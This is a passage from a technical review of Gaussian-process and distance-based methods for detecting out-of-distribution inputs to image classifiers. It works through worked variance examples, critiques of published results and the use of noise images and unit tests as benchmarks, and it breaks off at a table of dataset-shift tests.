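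The SNGP papers contain some evidence on the other side, from tests on artificially corrupted images. The measure is expected calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the 2022 figures are 0.153 for the plain network, 0.099 for SNGP and 0.092 for the ensemble. In the same order, they are 0.258, 0.060 and 0.146 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and 0.103, 0.045 and 0.047 on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

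SNGP is much better calibrated under corruption than a plain network, and on CIFAR-100 it also clearly beats the ensemble. This only partly answers the objection, because on CIFAR-10 its calibration error is still about six times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones (0.017). The figures also concern the final class probabilities, which can be reasonably calibrated even if the variance does not follow the error rate. Normalization contributes almost nothing here either, since the Gaussian process layer alone achieves a calibration error of 0.100 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.059 on corrupted CIFAR-100.

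### Uncertainty about the network itself

SNGP treats the features as known. Fortuin and colleagues point out that it therefore captures epistemic uncertainty about the latent function given the features, but not about the network's weights. Another network trained on the same images might compute different features and place a new input further from the training data, but a single SNGP cannot account for this.

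In the 2022 table, an ensemble of SNGPs improves on the AUROC of a single SNGP by 0.018 and 0.021 when the OOD images come from the other CIFAR collection. When they come from SVHN, the ensemble's AUROC is 0.007 higher after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.008 lower after training on CIFAR-100. Disagreement between networks seems to help mostly with OOD images that resemble the training data.

Fortuin and colleagues also add a model of label noise. ImageNet, for example, has about 100 dog breeds that annotators often confuse. Their method, HetSNGP, adds random noise to the latent values, and a small network uses the features to predict the size of this noise and its correlation between classes. The Gaussian process represents epistemic uncertainty, and the noise represents aleatoric uncertainty. They report that HetSNGP outperforms its competitors on several sets of corrupted or unusually difficult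 images, and they offer an ensemble version to account for uncertainty about the weights.

A more recent method, FiD-GP, puts the Gaussian process on the network's weights. In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Patane and colleagues (2025) describe each layer's weights through a much smaller inducing matrix U. A normalizing flow, a learned, reversible transformation of a simple distribution, allows the posterior over U to be non-Gaussian. FiD-GP also compresses the network, and they report that it removes about 51 per cent of the parameters.

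For each selected layer, the detector multiplies the layer's activations by the gradient of the loss, computed as if the predicted label were correct. It then projects the result onto the space spanned by the rows of U and measures the remainder. The detection score is this remainder averaged over the layers, so it is not a posterior variance either. Inputs with a high score count as OOD. Lin and colleagues describe this as a single-pass method, although the gradients require a backward pass too.

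They claim a theoretical guarantee of near-perfect detection. Their lemma states that every ID input scores below every OOD input if S, the smallest remainder that the inducing part of the weights can produce, is more than twice the size of the part of the weights that U does not describe. They put S at about 0.15 and the undescribed part at about 0.03, which meets the condition, but they admit that they cannot prove the condition holds in general, because the OOD distribution is unknown during training. No such guarantee can cover all OOD inputs, because the score changes continuously with the input, so an OOD image that is almost identical to an ID image must receive almost the same score.

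To motivate their method, Lin and colleagues show that a network with a sparse variational Gaussian process gives heavily overlapping scores to CIFAR-100 images and OOD images from CIFAR-10. They attribute the overlap to the simple Gaussian form of the posterior. The choice of datasets also seems responsible, since every method in the table of 2022 SNGP results, including the ensembles, has an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82 on the same pair.

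## Gaussian processes fitted to the features of a frozen model

A user can freeze a pretrained network and fit a Gaussian process to the features it computes for their own examples, instead of training the two together. With a few dozen examples, the matrices are small enough for exact formulas, so this approach doesn't need SNGP's random features or DUE's inducing points.

Gaussian process probes (GPP), the method behind the olive example, do this for yes-or-no questions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's features to find out what those features represent. GPP doesn't use the network's training data, gradients or architecture, but Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot work with commercial models whose features are not accessible.

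For such a detector, "in-distribution" refers to the examples used to fit the probe, not to the network's training data. If a probe was fitted only to photographs of dogs and snakes, a photograph of a cat is OOD, even if the frozen network was trained on thousands of cats.

### From labels to two latent functions

Let a be the feature vector of an input and g(a) the unknown probability that the answer is yes. GPP finds a distribution for g(a) in four steps:

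1. Choose a Beta(ε, ε) prior for g(a). With ε below 1, probabilities near 0 and 1 are the most likely, which suits questions with clear answers. With ε = 1, all probabilities are equally likely, and with ε above 1, those near 0.5 are favoured.
2. Introduce two independent latent functions, f_α for yes and f_β for no, and set g = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ) with f = f_α − f_β. Both have a Gaussian process prior with the same constant mean and the same kernel. To match the Beta prior through the lognormal approximation of the Dirichlet transform, each needs the variance v = ln(1/ε + 1) and the mean ln ε − v/2 at every input.
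3. Turn each label into one real-valued observation of each function. For a yes, the same formulas with ε + s in place of ε give the target for f_α and its noise variance, v′. The target for f_β is simply its prior mean, with noise variance v. For a no, the two functions swap roles. The number s, called the strength, sets how much one label counts.
4. Apply the regression formulas to both functions. The mean of f is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances:

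$$V[f(a)] = 2k(a,a) - k_a^{\top}\left(K_\alpha^{-1}+K_\beta^{-1}\right)k_a$$

Here k_a holds the kernel values between a and the observed inputs, and K_α and K_β are the kernel matrices with the noise variances for f_α and f_β added to their diagonals.

### The cosine kernel

The second step requires k(a, a) = v for every feature vector. A kernel that satisfies this is

$$k(a,a') = v\,\frac{a^{\top}a'+1}{\sqrt{|a|^2+1}\,\sqrt{|a'|^2+1}}$$

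Apart from the factor v, this kernel is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors after a 1 is appended to each. The 1 serves as the constant term that a network's next layer would add to its weighted sum of features. The kernel therefore describes a prior over linear functions of the normalised features, much as the kernel xx′ described a prior over straight lines.

The formula printed in the paper has |a| + 1 under each root instead of |a|² + 1, which gives k(a, a) = v(|a|² + 1)/(|a| + 1). This equals v only for vectors of length 0 or 1. It is 9.2v for a vector of length 10 and keeps growing with length, so a detector built from the printed formula would make long feature vectors look unfamiliar merely because they are long. The version that Wang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 contains the same error. Their description of the kernel as a scaled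 cosine shows that they meant the squared norm.

### One observation

In their probing experiments, Wang and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and s = 5. Then v = ln 11 = 2.398 and v′ = 0.179, and before any observation the variance of f is 2v = 4.80. Suppose the probe sees one example, labelled yes, and a new input has cosine c with it. The variances of the two functions are

$$V[f_\alpha] = v - \frac{v^2c^2}{v+v'} = 2.40 - 2.23c^2, \qquad V[f_\beta] = v - \frac{v^2c^2}{2v} = 2.40 - 1.20c^2$$

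and the variance of f is therefore about 4.80 − 3.43c². Its mean is 4.69c.

| Cosine c | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 3.94 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 |
| −1 | −4.69 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

The last row looks odd for a novelty detector. An input whose features point in exactly the opposite direction from those of the only example is as familiar as the example, and the probe confidently predicts no. This happens because the prior is linear, and a linear function's value at one point fixes its value at the opposite point. It does not happen with features that are never negative, such as those from the last layer before classification in ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

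At c = 1, most of the remaining variance (1.20 of 1.37) belongs to f_β, the function for no, because a yes is only weak evidence about it. A second yes with the same features lowers the total to 0.89, while a no instead lowers it to 0.31. Contradictory labels therefore make an input look more familiar than matching labels do. This also happens with Laplace's method. The effect is small compared with the prior variance of 4.80, but it could affect the ranking of inputs close to the examples.

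### Only direction counts

Because the kernel is a cosine, moving further along a known direction adds almost no uncertainty. If the observed features have length 10, a new input with features ten times as long in the same direction has a variance of 1.39 instead of 1.37. The variance never exceeds 1.40, however long the vector becomes. With an RBF kernel and a length-scale of 1, the same input would be 90 length-scales away and have the full prior variance.

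Shortening the vector has more effect, because the appended 1 then makes up a larger part of it. The variance is 2.74 at length 1 and 4.76 for a feature vector of zeros.

As an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, the features of a ReLU network eventually change linearly, so the direction of the feature vector converges. GPP's variance therefore converges too, to a value that is high only if the limiting direction is unlike those of the training features.

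How much information a kernel discards by ignoring the length of the feature vector depends on the network. *MOOD* (2026) benchmarked 17 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, and the detector that used only this length had a mean AUROC of 0.500, which is chance. This suggests that a kernel that ignores length loses little information in these networks. They are regression networks, however, and length may be more informative in image classifiers.

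A more serious limitation is that an input combining known directions can look as familiar as the examples themselves. Suppose the probe was fitted to a dog, labelled yes, and a snake, labelled no, whose features are at right angles. A new input halfway between the two directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Its variance is 1.37, the same as at the dog or the snake, because the value of a linear function at two points determines its value at every combination of them. An OOD image whose features mix those of familiar animals can therefore go undetected. More varied examples span more directions, so fewer inputs can look unfamiliar.

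### Why the score is not episteme

Wang and colleagues define episteme, their measure of certainty, as the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a):

$$\text{episteme} = -H[g(a)] = \mu + 2E\left[\ln(1+e^{-f})\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e V)$$

where μ and V are the latent mean and variance. In the example with one observation, episteme is 3.15 at a cosine of 1, 0.80 at 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.

They tested whether episteme and alea (the average uncertainty about the label) behave sensibly on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images that each show a single object in a room. The questions were about colours, such as whether the floor has a warm colour. They randomly changed some yes labels to no, so that the true probability of yes was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For every number of observations, GPP's probabilities correlated more strongly with the true ones than those of an ensemble of linear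 probes did.

When the true probability was 0.5, GPP's predictions gathered around 0.5 as episteme rose. The ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had 8 or more observations, and its episteme was higher with 2 observations than with more. This is good evidence that GPP can distinguish an ambiguous label from a shortage of data, though only on familiar kinds of image.

For OOD detection, they nevertheless replaced episteme with the latent variance, which the README of *GPax*, Google Research's code for the method, also recommends. One reason is speed. They also show that the entropy of g is always below that of f, which depends only on the variance. But the entropy of g can be low even where the variance is high, so the two are not interchangeable. Their practical reason is more convincing. They found that the variance works well however strongly the prior favours probabilities near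 0 and 1.

Episteme can rate an input that resembles the training examples as less familiar than one that is completely unfamiliar. Among distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the uniform one has the highest entropy, which is 0, so episteme is lowest when all probabilities are equally plausible. With ε = 0.01, the prior favours probabilities near 0 and 1, and a completely unfamiliar input has a variance of 9.2 and an episteme of 0.28. If the probe was fitted to two examples with identical features, one labelled yes and the other no, a new input that has a cosine of 0.84 with them has an episteme of only about 0.01. Its variance is about 3.0, which correctly ranks it as more familiar than the completely unfamiliar input.

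### The experiment with noise images

Wang and colleagues tested detection on images of uniform noise, in which every pixel value is random. They passed these images through the frozen network and gave the resulting features to the detectors, as they did with real images.

The first test used 1,024 images from 3D Shapes and 1,024 noise images. The experimenters had trained the small frozen network on 3D Shapes to recognise 64 combinations of shape, size and colour. Each probe predicted the answer to one of the colour questions.

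The second test used photographs from the validation part of ImageNet. The experimenters grouped its classes into broad categories with the help of WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and set up ten tasks that each compare two categories:

- dogs with snakes, birds or cats;
- birds with snakes, cats, fish or lizards;
- fish with lizards or snakes;
- snakes with lizards.

For each task, the test set contained 128 new photographs from the two categories and 128 noise images. The frozen networks were ResNet-50 and CoCa-Base, a model trained on captioned images.

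GPP competed with four other detectors:

- the top class probability of a single linear probe;
- the Mahalanobis distance;
- the distance to the nearest neighbours among the observed features;
- the variance of the predictions of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the observations.

The resampled probes are the closest relative of GPP, since they also represent a distribution over classifiers.

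The results are curves of the AUROC against the number of observations, without a table of values. Wang and colleagues claim that GPP needed few observations and was about as good as the best competitor on each task, though not necessarily the best itself. This consistency would be useful to somebody who has to choose a detector in advance, because a competitor that does well on one task may do badly on another. However, the experiment used only one kind of OOD input, noise, which is unfamiliar to the frozen network as well as to the probe. It therefore doesn't test how a dog-and-snake probe responds to a photograph of a cat, although the other ImageNet categories could have supplied such images.

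### Why GPP beat the Mahalanobis distance

Wang and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance did worse than GPP, and they offer a tentative explanation. The distance requires inverting a covariance matrix with one row per feature, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With fewer observations than features, the estimated variance is zero in most directions, so the matrix has no inverse. The distance then uses only the few directions in which the observations differ.

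Suppose two observations have features (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their variance is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The pseudoinverse, which is usually used instead, ignores the second direction, so the point (0, 50) has a distance of zero and looks normal. Noise images may well produce features in directions that the observations do not cover, and GPP assigns its full prior variance to those directions.

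Adding λI to the covariance, where λ is a small positive number, removes this defect. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this when computing the Mahalanobis distance on frozen features. With λ = 0.01, the squared distance of (0, 50) in the example is 250,000 instead of zero.

GPP contains such a term already. Let ψ(a) be the feature vector with a 1 appended, rescaled to length √v, and let τᵢ be the noise variance of f_α at observation i. Then an equivalent formula for the variance is

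$$V[f_\alpha(a)] = \psi(a)^{\top}\Big(I+\sum_i \tfrac{1}{\tau_i}\,\psi(a_i)\psi(a_i)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\psi(a)$$

This is close to a squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin, and the matrix I ensures that the inverse exists. Wang and colleagues stress that the two methods differ in principle, because GPP measures similarity between function values and the Mahalanobis distance measures similarity between features. This difference is slight with a linear prior. Much of GPP's advantage with few observations probably comes from I. If so, a regularised Mahalanobis distance would have been a closer competitor.

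### GP-Adapter

Later work applies the idea to many classes and to CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify a photograph without any example images by comparing the photograph's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog". *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification* (2024) replaces the linear classifier usually added to CLIP and similar models with its Bayesian counterpart, a Gaussian process. It does this because a single fitted classifier tends to overfit a handful of images and gives no reliable estimate of its uncertainty.

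*GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) builds a detector from many small Gaussian processes fitted to the features of a frozen CLIP model. Each class has two, one for images and one for text. Each process is a one-class regression in which all training targets are 1, as in Kemmler and colleagues (2010). With 16 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the image kernel matrices have 256,000 entries in total, whereas a single Gaussian process for all 16,000 images would need 256 million.

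The image process has an RBF kernel. Since CLIP's vectors all have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2c, where c is again their cosine, and the kernel depends only on direction here too:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|z-z'|^2}{2\theta^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{1-c}{\theta^2}\right)$$

Unlike GPP's kernel, it lets the correlation fall quickly as the angle grows. The input halfway between a dog and a snake has a cosine of 0.71 with each. With a length-scale θ of 0.25, its correlation with either is only 0.009, so the input keeps nearly all its prior variance.

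The text process uses a linear kernel to compare the new image's vector with the vectors of seven sentences about the class. Saito and colleagues chose different kernels because CLIP's image and text vectors form separate clusters, even when they represent the same thing, and Euclidean distance between the clusters could be misleading.

GP-Adapter combines the two processes by weighting the image mean by 0.15 and the text mean by 0.85. It weights the variances by the squares of these numbers, 0.0225 and 0.7225, so the text variance counts about 32 times as much as the image variance. The kernel that responds to distance between images therefore has little influence on the combined uncertainty unless the image variance is far larger than the text variance.

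### Length-scales and the score in GP-Adapter

Saito and colleagues choose each class's length-scale by the marginal likelihood but, unusually, reject any value whose log marginal likelihood exceeds −5. Because all the targets are 1, a kernel that treats the images as almost identical predicts them best. With two images, and the kernel's output variance fitted as well, the log marginal likelihood rises from −2.29 when the correlation between the images is 0.5 to −0.19 when it is 0.99. It keeps rising as the length-scale grows, but a very long length-scale gives low variance to almost any input. The upper limit therefore acts mainly as a cap on the length-scale.

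The detector turns the combined means into class probabilities with a softmax and multiplies the top probability by a factor that depends on the variances:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_c p_c\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2_{\max}-\sigma^2_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\max}+\sigma^2_{\min}}\right)$$

Here σ²_max and σ²_min are the largest and smallest variances across the classes, and the detection score is the negative of this confidence. An ID image should be close to the examples of one class and far from the rest, which gives a wide range of variances. An OOD image should be far from the examples of every class. For example, the factor is 1.78 if the variances run from 0.1 to 0.8, and 1.07 if they run from 0.7 to 0.8. Saito and colleagues report that this range separated ID from OOD images better than the variance of the predicted class did.

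The factor depends only on the ratio of the two variances. Variances ranging from 0.1 to 0.2 give the same factor as variances ranging from 0.5 to 1.0, although the second input is much less familiar. Each class also has its own fitted prior variance, so the range need not be narrow even for an image unrelated to every class.

### Results on ImageNet

In the main test, all 1,000 ImageNet classes were ID, and the detectors that learn from examples used 16 images per class. The four OOD test sets were iNaturalist (photographs of living species), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. None shares a class with ImageNet. The competitors included MCM, which uses CLIP's sentences without any example images, and CoOp and LoCoOp, which adjust the sentences by gradient descent. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

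| AUROC | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.9461 | 0.9256 | 0.8976 | 0.8610 | 0.9076 |
| CoOp | 0.9359 | 0.9242 | 0.8989 | 0.9059 | 0.9162 |
| LoCoOp | 0.9520 | 0.9389 | 0.9124 | 0.9105 | 0.9285 |
| GP-Adapter | 0.9678 | 0.9236 | 0.9037 | 0.8937 | 0.9212 |
| GP-Adapter + CoOp | 0.9653 | 0.9302 | 0.9158 | 0.9174 | 0.9322 |
| GP-Adapter + LoCoOp | 0.9723 | 0.9360 | 0.9156 | 0.9194 | 0.9358 |

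Alone, GP-Adapter beats LoCoOp only on iNaturalist. It does so without any gradient descent, which may matter more to some users than a difference of 0.007 in the average. The average FPR95 is 36.0 per cent for GP-Adapter, 33.4 for LoCoOp and 30.2 for the two combined. (Saito and colleagues describe OOD images as the positive class. Taken literally, this would make their FPR95 the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of OOD images. The AUROC is the same either way.)

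They say that adding GP-Adapter to the other methods consistently improves detection. In this table it does for CoOp, but not on every dataset for LoCoOp, whose AUROC on SUN falls from 0.9389 to 0.9360. When they kept only 100 ImageNet classes, adding GP-Adapter lowered LoCoOp's average AUROC slightly, from 0.9697 to 0.9691. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it raised the average from 0.8960 to 0.9032 but again lowered the AUROC on SUN.

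GP-Adapter also needs enough examples to outperform MCM, which uses none. It was about as good as MCM with 1, 2 or 4 images per class, and consistently better with 8 or more. Its accuracy on ImageNet itself was 70.3 per cent with 16 images per class, compared with 68.5 for MCM and 71.9 for CoOp.

The variance factor improved the AUROC only modestly when GP-Adapter was used alone. It helped much more with CoOp's sentences, and somewhat with LoCoOp's. Most of GP-Adapter's own success therefore comes from the posterior means, as with SNGP, and is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

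The result with LoCoOp also depends heavily on the limit of −5. Without a limit, the average AUROC was 0.9293, hardly better than LoCoOp alone. Saito and colleagues varied the limit and the image weight separately, apparently on the same four OOD test sets, and the default values are the ones that gave the highest AUROC. If they chose the defaults for this reason, OOD data influenced the detector, although the method is supposed to need none. In *Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes*, Chen, Sung and colleagues (2024) criticize other detectors for relying on OOD data, because such data are not always available before a system goes into use.

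GP-Adapter and GPP were tested on very different tasks. GP-Adapter was tested on semantic shift, with real photographs of things outside its 1,000 classes as the OOD images, while GPP had to distinguish photographs of two kinds of animal from random pixels. The GP-Adapter paper does not compare its method with GPP, and the two papers share no OOD test set, so their results do not show which detector is better.

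## Uniform noise as a test

Wang and colleagues tested GPP on only one kind of OOD image, random pixels, which are among the oldest test inputs in this field. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used them alongside real images to test the top class probability as a detection score. The last column of the table gives the average top probability on the OOD images.

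| Training set | OOD images | AUROC | Average top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 0.99 | 83% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in various typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |

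Noise was not always easy to detect with this score. The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident about noise than about photographs of scenes, and its AUROC was lower on noise. On MNIST, the kind of noise also made a clear difference.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) kept noise in their tests in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. For uniform noise, they drew each colour value of each pixel independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, they used a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipped the values to the same range. About 62 per cent of the Gaussian values end up at exactly 0 or 1, so the images look more like random dots in saturated colours than like faint grain.

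The ODIN detector modifies the top class probability by dividing the network's outputs by a large constant before the softmax and shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The table compares the FPR95 (in per cent) of the original and modified scores on uniform noise and on shrunken photographs from Tiny ImageNet.

| Network and training set | Noise, top probability | Noise, ODIN | Photographs, top probability | Photographs, ODIN |
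|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 7.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 25.5 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 0.5 | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 55.9 |

ODIN detects nearly all the noise in every row, but in the last row it still accepts more than half of the photographs. Testing on noise alone would not have revealed this weakness. The noise results also benefited from tuning, because Liang and colleagues tuned both changes on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD test set, including noise. They report, however, that the choice of tuning images appears not to matter.

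### Detecting noise with one line of arithmetic

A 224 × 224 colour image, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 values. In uniform noise, each value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. The average over the whole image has a standard deviation of 0.289 / √150,528 = 0.0007. This average lies within 0.001 of 0.5 in about 82 per cent of draws and within 0.003 in practically all of them, whereas the average brightness of photographs varies far more.

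Average brightness alone would still confuse noise with a photograph that happens to be mid-grey on average. The contrast between neighbouring pixels is a better clue:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r,c}\,|x_{r,c+1}-x_{r,c}|$$

The sum covers every pair of horizontal neighbours in each of the three colours, so N = 149,856. Two independent uniform values differ by 1/3 on average, and with so many pairs the standard deviation of s(x) is only about 0.0007, so practically every noise image scores between 0.330 and 0.337.

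A photograph would need the equivalent of a jump from black to white at every third pixel to score 1/3. A smooth gradient from black to white scores 0.004. Ordinary photographs contain skies, walls, skin and blurred backgrounds, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so a threshold of 0.3 should separate photographs from noise almost perfectly.

This detector is one line of arithmetic that uses no training data, classes or posterior, yet its AUROC on uniform noise should be close to 1. A Gaussian process that also achieves an AUROC close to 1 on this test therefore performs about as well as this detector.

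Noise is not especially far from photographs in pixel distance, so distance does not explain why it is easy to detect. A noise image is about 112 units from a plain mid-grey image, while a black image and a white image are 388 units apart. Noise could therefore be harder to detect with a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel than with the contrast rule.

The rule also depends on how the experimenter prepares the noise. If they generate it at twice the size and then shrink it by averaging blocks of four pixels, s(x) falls to about 0.16. This is still high for a photograph, but a threshold of 0.3 would not detect the noise.

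### A thousand noise images may be little better than one

Any two noise images differ in nearly every pixel, but their statistics are almost identical, and those statistics probably affect a neural network's features more than individual pixels do. ResNet-50, for example, applies the same filters across the image and averages the responses over a 7 × 7 grid to get its final features. In a noise image, every cell contains the same kind of random texture. If the cells were independent, the average would vary only one-seventh as much from image to image as the response in a single cell. The cells cover overlapping parts of the image, so the real reduction is smaller, but noise images probably still end up close together in feature space.

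Published scores give some indirect support for this. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the top class probability had an AUROC of 0.891 on uniform noise but an FPR95 of 99.6 per cent. This odd combination restricts where the noise images can lie:

1. Rank the ID images from least to most confident. An AUROC of 0.891 means that the average noise image is more confident than only 10.9 per cent of them.
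2. An FPR95 of 99.6 per cent means that nearly every noise image is more confident than the lowest 5 per cent.
3. If nearly all the noise images rank above 5 per cent and their average is 10.9, at most 39 per cent of them can rank above 20 per cent.

At least 60 per cent of the noise images therefore fall into a range of confidence that contains only 15 per cent of the ID images. The paper addresses this with a linear model, fitted at test time, that predicts an input's score from its features. The model reduced the FPR95 to 0.01 per cent, as one would expect if the noise images were together on one side of the ID images.

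The results of Liang and colleagues are also consistent with this. With the top class probability as the score, replacing DenseNet with Wide ResNet changed the FPR95 by less than 5 percentage points on each of the five photographic test sets, but by 22 points on uniform noise for CIFAR-10 and 10 points for CIFAR-100. When all the test images have similar features, the FPR95 depends heavily on whether the network happens to be confident in that region of feature space. These results don't prove that the features are close together, since images with very different features can receive the same confidence.

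If all the noise images had the same score, the AUROC would be the share of ID images that score lower. Testing 10,000 noise images instead of one would shrink the error bars, but it would give no more information about the detector, because every image would test it at the same point.

Meaningless images can also be much harder to detect than random noise. *A Uniform Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used the same two noise recipes and added 10,000 "fooling images" per network. An evolutionary algorithm altered these images until the network assigned them to a class with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, although no person could recognise anything in them. The top class probability and ODIN accepted most of them as ID. These errors were almost inevitable because the algorithm had selected the images for high confidence, but they show that random noise covers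 only a small part of the space of meaningless images.

### Seventeen unit tests

Failure on noise is more informative than success. Programmers use unit tests to check that a piece of software handles very simple cases, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, apply the idea to detectors for ImageNet classifiers. They made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images each:

- unsmoothed noise, including uniform noise, Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every colour value is 0 or 1 with equal probability) and photographs with their pixels shuffled;
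- smoothed noise of several kinds, including blobs;
- plain images in black, white, a random grey or a random colour;
- images made of three coloured blocks or of up to 20 coloured stripes.

A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10 per cent. Bitterwolf and colleagues count failures instead of averaging, because an FPR95 of 20 per cent would be very bad for plain images but would hardly show in an average over many test sets.

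The contrast rule would fail most of these tests. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches uniform and Rademacher noise but misses plain images, which score zero, and the faintest Gaussian noise in the set (standard deviation 0.05), which scores about 0.06.

Bitterwolf and colleagues combined eleven detection methods with a wide range of networks. Surprisingly many combinations failed, and the methods that failed most often were ones that often do well on real photographs. The Mahalanobis distance, a relative version of it and ViM each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 networks. ViM measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features, and combines this with the class outputs. The cosine score, the similarity in direction between an input's features and the nearest class average, failed more than one test on only 7 of the 26.

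The table gives the FPR95, in per cent, for some of the combinations. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset.

| Network and score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes | Rademacher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, top probability | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
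| Pretrained ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, ViM | 0.0 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Plain images matter because a broken or covered camera can produce them. A detector that accepts every black frame as a normal photograph is dangerous even if it flags unfamiliar animals reliably.

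Some combinations of model and detector failed on uniform noise but rejected most images of another kind of noise, so passing one noise test does not guarantee passing another. With DeiT3, a vision transformer, trained only on the standard ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 99.5 per cent of uniform noise images but only 6.8 per cent of photographs with shuffled pixels. It did slightly better than the top class probability on photographs of unseen classes. ViM with another vision transformer accepted 94.8 per cent of uniform noise images but only 12.2 per cent of Rademacher noise images.

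Whether a score fails also depends on the network it is used with. On the DeiT3 network, the Mahalanobis distance failed 14 of the 17 tests and the top class probability failed 3. On BiT, another pretrained network, the Mahalanobis distance passed all 17, while the top class probability failed 11 and accepted 81 per cent of the photographs with shuffled pixels.

### Why distances in feature space can miss noise

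One possible reason for these failures is that an OOD image can be unusually close to the class average as well as unusually far from it. Suppose the features of a class have 768 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an ID image from the class average is then about 768, with a standard deviation of 39. If a plain or noisy image produces weak features at a squared distance of 500, it scores as more familiar than practically every real member of the class.

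A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel would have the same problem with these features. A typical training image is about 28 units from the centre of the class and about 39 units from a new ID image. The empty centre therefore has a higher correlation with the training data, and a lower variance, than a real ID image. Real features are less evenly spread, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

*Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that normalising every feature vector to the same length effectively remedies the failures of the Mahalanobis distance on these unit tests. This fits the explanation, since a weak feature vector then no longer lies near the centre, and it also fits the good results of the cosine score.

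GPP's kernel normalises the features too, which may be another reason GPP beat the Mahalanobis distance on noise images. If so, the advantage comes from the normalisation and not from the distribution over classifiers. Comparing GPP with the Mahalanobis distance on normalised features would show how much of the advantage remains.

### Interpreting a high or low score on noise

A high AUROC on uniform noise shows that a detector avoids one gross failure on one network. It is weak evidence that the detector can recognize unseen classes, because the contrast rule would score just as well and cannot tell a cat from a dog. It is also weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty produces the score, since many quantities separate noise from photographs. Differences between detectors that all score close to 1 are even weaker evidence, and testing on more noise images does not make them stronger evidence.

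A low AUROC or a high FPR95 justifies the stronger conclusion that the detector's uncertainty does not grow with unfamiliarity for that combination of score and network, because the detector accepts images that are obviously unlike the training data. The same score may still work on another network, as the BiT results show.

If a detector fails this test, putting the contrast rule in front of it would hide the failure without fixing the cause, and black frames would still get through. Developers would do better to run the other sixteen tests and check the lengths of the feature vectors.

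## Dataset shift and unseen classes as tests

In practice, a camera is more likely to produce blurred photographs of familiar objects, or sharp photographs of objects from classes the classifier wasn't trained on, than images of random pixels. Researchers have built test sets for both cases, but they disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred photographs.

### Graded corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) made graded dataset shift a standard test. Earlier work had measured uncertainty on completely different datasets, while this paper examined how uncertainty changes as the data move step by step away from the training data.

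| Training data | Shifted version | Separate OOD set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | The same digits, increasingly rotated or moved sideways | notMNIST (letters) |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 kinds of corruption at 5 severities | SVHN house numbers |
| ImageNet | The same 80 corruptions | – |
| Newsgroup posts on 10 topics | Posts on 10 other topics | Sentences from another text collection |
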